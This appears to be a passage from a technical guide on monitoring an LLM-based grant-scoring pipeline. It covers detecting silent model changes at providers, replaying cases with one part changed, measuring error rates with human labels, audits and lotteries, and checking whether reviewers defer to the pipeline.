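The 37 suspected changes in the survey of 189 live endpoints came from a combined 42.8 years of observation, or about one change per endpoint every 14 months. The researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed smaller ones. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be stable.

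The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting model changes through endpoints that return only text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the output. At the lowest temperature, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but a border input produces different ones across repeated requests. Even a small change in the model tends to break the tie, so one of those tokens stops appearing.

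To find border inputs, the software sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers vary. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later requests three more to each. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all be the same by chance 25% of the time. This would happen for all five prompts at once only about 0.1% of the time.

The method reached 0.9 accuracy for $2.20 a year, while the next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at a similar cost. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 live endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

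The operator may need to find new border inputs after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint.

A detected model change does not necessarily alter any decisions. On one endpoint in the log-probability survey, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. The test also cannot distinguish a new model from new serving software. A detection is therefore a reason to score the reference cases, not proof of a fault. A negative result does not rule out changes elsewhere in the pipeline, because the letter "x" does not test the rubric or the stored records.

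### Replaying cases with one part changed

Replay means running past cases again with one part of the pipeline changed and the rest held fixed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a completed transcript cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. For example, if an application scored 7.4 alongside five high-scoring records, only rerunning it with different records can show whether the original five affected the score.

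Suppose the foundation's mean score has risen from 6.2 to 6.9. During the same months, the memory store grew and the provider updated the model. The operator scores the same 300 applications with every combination of old or new model and old or new store.

| | Old memory store | New memory store |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| New model | 6.7 | 6.9 |

With the old store, the new model raises the mean by 6.7 − 6.2 = 0.5. With the old model, the new store raises it by 6.3 − 6.2 = 0.1. Together they raise it by 0.7, which is 0.1 more than the sum of the separate effects. This extra amount is the interaction:

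6.9 − 6.7 − 6.3 + 6.2 = 0.1

An interaction would appear if, for example, the new model followed stored scores more closely than the old one did.

The operator can also divide the interaction equally between the two changes. The new model adds 0.5 with the old store and 0.6 with the new one, an average of 0.55. The new store adds 0.1 with the old model and 0.2 with the new one, an average of 0.15. The two averages add up to the total change of 0.7. They are called Shapley values, and they are a standard way to divide a joint effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a Shapley estimator to attribute agents' failures to particular steps, though it validated the method only on synthetic examples.

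Noise between runs makes the smaller effects in the table uncertain. If the pipeline scores each application once in each cell, the averaged effects of the model and the store have a standard error of about 0.035, so both stand clear of the noise. The interaction has a standard error of 0.07 and could easily be chance. Scoring each application five times in each cell would reduce that to 0.03, but would take 6,000 scores instead of 1,200.

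If the standard deviation is still 1.8, the means imply that the foundation now makes about 96 grants a day instead of 66. With the new model and the old store, it would make about 87, so restoring the old store would remove less than a third of the increase.

The table compares the two stores as they are, without showing how they came to differ. The new model wrote some of the records in the new store, so part of the memory effect may be a delayed result of the model update. To measure the update's total effect, the operator would need to start two copies of the pipeline from the day of the update, one with each model, and let each build its own store.

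Sometimes the provider has already withdrawn the old model. If the 300 applications date from before the update, the logs contain their scores with the old model and old store. The operator can run the new model with either store, but can't run the old model with the new store. In the example, the operator would measure a rise of 0.5 from the model and a further 0.2 from the store, with the interaction included in the 0.2.

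The same approach works for prompts, although adding an old and a new prompt doubles the table to eight cells. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar test for agents that use tools. The software feeds the recorded tool results to a new model or prompt and compares the verdicts, without using a live system.

### Comparing runs with and without memory

Removing the records shows whether they influence scores, but it also shortens the prompt. A good test therefore includes irrelevant text of similar length in their place.

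*The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) did this with web-browsing agents. Each agent attempted the same task without memory and then with a short note in its prompt, from the same starting state and with random sampling turned off. The note contained helpful advice, plausible but wrong advice, or good advice for a different task. The next table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, on 231 tasks when the note stayed in the prompt throughout.

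| Model | Success without memory | Helpful note | Wrong note | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | +25.5 | −9.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | +29.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | +30.7 | −21.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9% | +29.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 |

Irrelevant notes made little difference, so extra text does not explain the other results. The researchers used a sign-flip test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. If a note has no effect, each pair of runs is as likely to favour one version as the other. The software randomly flips the signs of the pairs' differences 10,000 times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one.

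Wrong notes did more damage to models that succeeded more often without memory. In a separate test on 77 tasks, five models followed the wrong advice at the first step at similar rates, from 63% to 72%, so the better models lost more mainly because they had more successes to lose. Upgrading a pipeline's model may therefore change how much harm a bad record does.

The foundation could score 300 applications three times, once with their usual records, once with no records, and once with unrelated text of the same length that contains no scores. Comparing the results from the first and third runs would isolate the effect of the records' content.

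### Changing the content of a history

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, separated content from length in another way. They had seven models play four repeated games in which players do best together by cooperating but can each gain by defecting. Giving agents a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when given the last two rounds and 20.6% when given the last 80.

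Cooperation could have fallen because of the length of the prompt or the betrayals recorded in it. In one of the games, the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp quote figures for one model, in which it rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.

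The experiment clearly shows that content matters, but it doesn't rule out harm from length. The invented rounds encouraged cooperation, which could have outweighed any such harm. Agents can also respond differently to hand-written histories than to their own records.

A smaller change would suit the foundation better, such as keeping the same five records and replacing only their scores, for example with scores from the reference period. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested changes of this kind on agents that reuse logged results. Swapping the scores between records changed the agents' decisions, but moving intact records to other positions did not. If the foundation found the same pattern, it could stop investigating record order and concentrate on the stored scores.

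### Checking that a replay is faithful

The operator should first replay some cases with every part unchanged. In the two-by-two example, the replay with the old model and old store should reproduce the logged mean of 6.2. For 300 applications, run noise gives the difference between the replayed and logged means a standard error of 0.05, so a replayed mean below 6.1 or above 6.3 suggests that some part has changed.

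Comparing replays only with each other can miss differences from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated agent task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot left out the position of the random number generator, and saving and restoring that position removed every difference. The final result of the task never changed, so checking only final results would have missed the problem. These tests used a fixed program instead of a language model.

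*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports a similar problem in 71 recorded agent runs. Rerunning the recorded code with its declared settings reproduced the printed output, database changes and test results of 42 runs. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the extra 26 had differed only in printed text in the first rerun, and just four had different database contents. The operator should therefore decide in advance which differences matter.

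Exact replay is often impossible with a rented model, because identical requests can return different answers. In that case the operator has to compare averages over many cases, as in the two-by-two table.

### What to store

A replay is possible only if the pipeline saved the right information at the time. For each application, the log should contain:

- the application as it arrived, and the text that the software extracted from it
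- the full prompt in the form that the model received, with the version of the rubric
- the retrieved records in their original order, including their scores
- the model's name and version, any configuration code that the provider returned, and the time of the request
- the temperature, length limit and other settings, along with any random seed
- the model's complete response, and the score, cut-off and verdict that the code derived from it

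The operator should also keep dated copies of the memory store, the search index and the search model, and record the version of all the surrounding code. If the software makes random choices of its own, such as which records to sample, the log should include the state of its random number generator. For a model on the operator's own machines, the operator should save the weights and the version of the serving software. For a rented model, the nearest substitute is the results of regular log-probability or border-input tests. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the model described in a provider's documents may not be the one users receive, so those documents may not be enough.

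Saving the retrieved text matters more than saving record numbers, because someone may later edit or delete a record. If each application's log takes 40 kilobytes, the foundation would store only about 3 gigabytes a year.

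## Checking whether the decisions got worse

Even after finding which part of a pipeline changed, the operator needs an error rate to tell whether its decisions got worse. Suppose the foundation counts a verdict as an error if a panel of careful experts would reverse it. On a normal day, the pipeline gives 200 verdicts. It rightly funds 51 applications, wrongly funds 15 and wrongly rejects another 15, so its error rate is 30 in 200, or 15%.

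### Drift without error, and error without drift

A confusion table sorts verdicts by whether they were right. In the first example, stronger applications start to arrive, and each cell shows the daily count before and after that change.

| | Deserved funding | Did not deserve funding |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 51 → 75 | 15 → 15 |
| Rejected | 15 → 15 | 119 → 95 |

The foundation now makes 90 grants a day instead of 66, and the mean score rises from 6.2 to about 6.8. Most alarms would sound, but the error rate is still 15%.

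The second example gives numbers for the earlier case, in which applications look the same as before but some of their methods have stopped working.

| | Deserved funding | Did not deserve funding |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 51 → 36 | 15 → 30 |
| Rejected | 15 → 30 | 119 → 104 |

The error rate doubles to 30%, although the foundation still makes 66 grants a day and the scores have the same distribution.

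Steady scores can mean that a model barely distinguishes between cases. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave mean scores of 3.4 to clearly weak manuscripts and 6.8 to clearly strong ones. Two language models that read only the text gave every group a mean between 7.0 and 7.2. A pipeline built on either model would produce steady scores almost regardless of what applicants sent.

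A model can also still rank cases well while its scores become less accurate as probabilities. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a nine-year study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. Because the foundation uses a fixed cut-off, a similar drift would change verdicts even if the ranking stayed accurate.

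### What proxies can detect while outcomes are late

A proxy is a signal that the operator can use before the outcomes arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* divides proxies into seven categories and rates how well each covers a change in the relation between cases and outcomes, as in the second example. The grant examples below are invented.

| Proxy | Example for the foundation | Main blind spot | Rating |
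|---|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | Weekly mean and spread | Errors that leave the scores alone | None |
| Input features | Length, field, budget | The same, and it reacts to harmless changes | None |
| Model uncertainty | Variation between runs | Confident mistakes | Weak |
| Disagreement between models | A second model's verdicts | Mistakes that both models make | Moderate |
| Operational signals | Complaints, staff overrides | Delays of days or weeks, and other causes | Moderate |
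| Early outcomes | First-year project reports | Early results may be untypical | Moderate |
| Approximate labels | Automatic budget checks | Errors in the checks, which applicants may learn to pass | Moderate |

The ratings are the author's judgments, and the one for disagreement between models seems too favorable. If the applications look the same and neither model has changed, the two models will disagree as often as before. A second model would help only if it had learned from more recent outcomes.

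The paper's experiment tested the first three proxies on 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. It trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and used the proxies to monitor five more 30-day windows. The software combined the proxies with the age and completeness of the available labels to score, from 0 to 1, how well the evidence supported decisions.

When the researcher added random noise to three of the inputs, the proxies detected the change in all five windows, whether or not the labels were also altered. When only the labels changed, the proxies detected nothing in any window. By the last window of that test, the evidence score was 0.294 when calculated from the proxies, the same as with no change, but 0.008 when calculated from the labels.

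The failure follows from the design, since none of the three proxies uses labels. The perfect results are also weaker than they look, because even the smallest amount of noise pushed the measure of input change to its worst possible value. Detection also required a gap of more than 0.05 from the same window without noise, and nobody running a live pipeline has that noise-free window to compare against.

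The evidence score fell below 0.5 after about 32 days without labels even when nothing changed, so the paper tentatively suggests checking real outcomes more often than every 30 days. That interval depends on the paper's assumption about how quickly evidence goes stale. The foundation's outcomes take years to appear, so it has to get its labels from people.

### Correcting a cheap check with human labels

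Experts can't judge every application, but a second language model can. Prediction-powered estimation uses the model's judgments on all the applications and corrects them with human labels on a few.

Suppose the second model rereads a month's 6,000 applications and marks 12% of the verdicts as wrong. Experts then judge a random sample of 200 and find that 15% are wrong. On those same 200, the second model had marked only 11%. It therefore finds 4 percentage points too few errors, and the corrected estimate is

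12% − (11% − 15%) = 16%

In symbols, the estimate is

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the overall error rate that the second model finds, and m is the number of human labels. For labelled case j, Ŷⱼ is 1 if the second model marks the verdict as wrong, and Yⱼ is 1 if the experts do. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is correct on average, however inaccurate the second model is. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n plus the variance of Ŷ − Y divided by m, where n is the number of cases that only the model judges. With thousands of model judgments, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample.

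Suppose both the experts and the second model found an error in 16 of the 200 cases, only the experts found one in 14, and only the model found one in 6. Using both sets of labels, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 11.6% to 20.4%. The experts' labels alone would give 15%, with an interval about a tenth wider. The second model's labels alone would give 12%, plus or minus 0.8 points, but that narrow interval doesn't account for the model's bias.

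Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels such a combination is worth:

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)]

N_lab is the number of human labels, N is the total number of cases, and ρ is the correlation between the automatic and human judgments. In the example, ρ² is 0.32, so the 200 labels give an estimate as precise as about 290 labels would without the automatic check. This figure applies to a refined version of the method that gives a less reliable check less weight. Here, that weight would be about 0.63, and the estimate would be 15.6% instead of 16%. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a check with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use.

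Using human labels to correct an automatic judge's estimates can remove a large bias, though it often improves precision only modestly. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a test in which the judge was off by about 13 percentage points. The correction removed the bias and gave 90% intervals that were 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone.

The labelled sample must meet these conditions:

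- The operator draws it at random from all the cases, rejected ones included. A sample of cases that looked suspicious would give the wrong correction.
- Nobody has used its cases to write or adjust the automatic check, because the check would then look more accurate than it is.
- It has at least 30 labels for each group under comparison. Thirty labels are enough for the method to work, but not for a precise answer. At an error rate of 15%, the standard error from 30 labels alone is 6.5 percentage points.

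It should also come from the same period as the cases it corrects, since the second model can drift too.

The correction is needed even when the check agrees closely with the experts. In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, tests on uncorrected scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often called "almost perfect". A check can agree closely with people overall and still score one group slightly too high. When there is little noise, that error looks like a real difference between the groups.

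### How long an alarm based on errors takes

Ordinary 95% intervals, like ordinary tests, are unreliable when checked daily. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that allow for repeated checks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to build an alarm in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

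At each step, their software combines a few human labels with automatic judgments of other cases. It then computes a lower bound L on the average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm sounds when

L > U + ε

where U is an upper bound on the original error rate and ε is the largest rise that the operator will tolerate. If the average never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most a chosen limit, which was 25% in most of the experiments. The guarantee holds however poor the automatic judge is, but it requires independent random draws at each step. A pipeline that reads its own past verdicts may not provide them.

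In one experiment, a small language model answered questions, and each step included one human-labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions that the model could not answer. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 when automatic judgments were used alongside the human labels, and at about step 530 with human labels alone.

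At 200 applications a day and 16 cases per step, people would label about 12 or 13 cases a day. The alarm would come 24 days after the change, and the foundation would have made nearly 1,600 more grants by then. Without the automatic judgments, the alarm would come a little over two days later.

A better judge shortens the delay. With an improved weighting of the automatic judgments, the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and step 509 with a small Qwen model. But human labels are still necessary. In a separate test on images, a method that used no labels after deployment gave no alarm during the experiment, although the error rate had crossed the limit.

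Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. If the same change came at step 2,000 instead of step 200, the average would take about 800 steps instead of 80 to cross the limit. For the foundation, 800 steps is 64 days, before any allowance for chance. Restarting the monitor every few months would prevent this, though each restart uses up more of the false-alarm budget.

This kind of alarm is therefore best for confirming a lasting decline. The foundation can react faster by having experts judge 200 recent applications as soon as any alarm on the scores sounds. The experts should also judge a few applications each week when no alarm has sounded, because some errors don't change the scores.

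### When only funded projects have outcomes

Even after years, the foundation learns only how the projects it funded turned out. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that courts have the same problem with bail, because they can see whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge released them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares the problem to verification bias in medicine, which distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when only selected patients get a definitive diagnosis.

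Judging the pipeline only by its funded projects can make a decline look like an improvement. On a normal day, 51 of the 66 funded projects (77%) deserve their grants. Suppose every score falls by 0.8 points, so the foundation makes only 37 grants, and 33 of those projects deserve them. The success rate rises to 89%. But the pipeline now wrongly rejects 33 applications instead of 15, and total errors rise from 30 to 37.

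*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a low score prevents the outcome that would have shown the score to be wrong. The solution is to give every case, whatever its score, a known chance of a trial or an audit.

### Audits, lotteries and blind re-scoring

In an audit, a person reviews the pipeline's verdict and corrects it if necessary. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues propose auditing every low-confidence decision and a random share of the rest (*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, 2026). They then give each error in the random share more weight, in inverse proportion to its chance of being audited.

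For example, the foundation could audit all 40 applications that score within half a point of the cut-off, and 16 (10%) of the other 160. If auditors find 12 errors among the 40 and two among the 16, each of those two represents ten errors, so the estimated total is 12 + 20 = 32 errors, or 16% of all 200 applications. Dividing the 14 errors found by the 56 audits would give 25%, which is too high because the audits concentrate on close calls.

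The method also adjusts how much to audit. When a random check finds an error, the software raises the confidence threshold, so auditors see more cases. When an error turns up among the cases that auditors always see, it lowers the threshold slightly. Over time, the share of errors that escape audit approaches a target α:

|share that escapes − α| ≤ (1/η + 1/γ) / n

Here η is the size of the adjustments, γ is the rate of random checks and n is the expected number of errors so far. With η at 0.01 and γ at 10%, the share of errors that escape is guaranteed to be within 5 percentage points of the target only after 2,200 errors, or about ten weeks at 32 errors a day. In the example, 18 of the 32 errors escape, so a target of 20% would require many more audits. The guarantee also assumes that auditors are always right, which is a strong assumption for grant applications.

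Randomised decisions provide real outcomes for cases that the pipeline would have rejected. The foundation could decide four of the 40 close calls each day by tossing a coin. Each day, about one application would gain a grant because of the coin toss and about one would lose one. After a year, about 365 projects from just below the cut-off would have funding. Comparing them with a similar number from just above could detect a difference in success rates of about ten percentage points, but only once the projects finish. The comparison would not show how applications that scored 2 would have performed.

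Several funders already use lotteries, though not to monitor an AI. The British Academy awards its small research grants by lottery among applications that pass a quality threshold, which about 60% do. Its applicant pool has grown by about 70% since the lottery began, so a funder that introduces a lottery should watch for changes in the applications it receives.

The main ethical objection to a lottery is that someone loses a grant by chance. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that an equal draw among everyone above a threshold can fund a clearly weaker proposal over a stronger one. Limiting the draw to a narrow band around the cut-off reduces this risk. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes that the chance of funding change smoothly with the score, which would also work for monitoring as long as the foundation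 records each chance. The objection is weaker near the cut-off, because noise between runs already decides many of these cases, and with an open lottery applicants at least know that chance is involved. Random decisions are much harder to defend where a wrong one could injure someone, as in medicine or bail.

In blind re-scoring, experts score a random sample of funded and rejected applications without seeing the pipeline's scores. This covers the full range of scores and takes days instead of years, but it measures agreement with experts rather than success. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) similarly uses expert judgments for patients whose natural recovery nobody could observe because of treatment decisions, and evaluates these patients separately from those with known outcomes. The foundation should likewise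 report agreement with experts separately from observed outcomes.

| | Random audits | Randomised decisions | Blind re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Corrected verdicts | Real outcomes near the cut-off | Independent expert scores |
| Delay | Days | Years | Days or weeks |
| Main cost | Reviewers' time | Grants for lower-scoring projects | More reviewers' time per case |
| Main limit | Reviewers may defer to the pipeline | Some applicants lose by chance | Experts disagree |

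For routine monitoring, blind re-scoring seems best, because its labels can also correct the automatic check. Audits are more useful for catching errors before they take effect. A small lottery is worth adding if the foundation wants to know whether its cut-off is in the right place.

### When the reviewers change

Human labels are a poor check if reviewers simply adopt the pipeline's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labeled quotes from community conversations. For quotes about vaccines and the pandemic, GPT-4's labels matched the majority choice 40% of the time among people who had not seen them and 81% to 87% of the time among people who had. GPT-4's measured accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers treated the labels from people who had seen its answers as correct,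 even though GPT-4's labels had not changed.

Some of the increase may be real improvement, since a model's suggestions can include things that people miss. The participants were also crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and experts might defer less. But the usual safeguards would not have revealed the problem, because people with suggestions felt more confident, took no less time, and failed hidden questions about basic understanding about as often as people without them.

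Showing reviewers the pipeline's score for a random half of the cases directly tests whether they defer to it. If they agree with 95 of 100 verdicts when they see the score and 85 of 100 when they don't, the gap is 2.4 standard errors, so they are probably deferring. In routine work, reviewers can record their own score before seeing the pipeline's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order for labelling text. The foundation should keep both answers and use the first to estimate errors.

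Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient over time, for example because new people join or a run of weak applications lowers their expectations. If the panel became half a point stricter, the pipeline's apparent error rate could rise by several percentage points even though the pipeline had not changed.

The foundation could check whether its reviewers have changed by mixing some old applications, unmarked, into their work each month and comparing the new scores with the old ones. If the pipeline's scores on its fixed reference cases are steady but the reviewers' scores on repeated cases have fallen, the reviewers have changed. The test needs a fair number of repeats. If a reviewer's two scores for the same application typically differ by 1.5 points, 40 repeats would reliably detect only shifts of about 0.7 points or more. The gap between the two readings should be long enough for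 reviewers to forget their first score, or they may repeat it.
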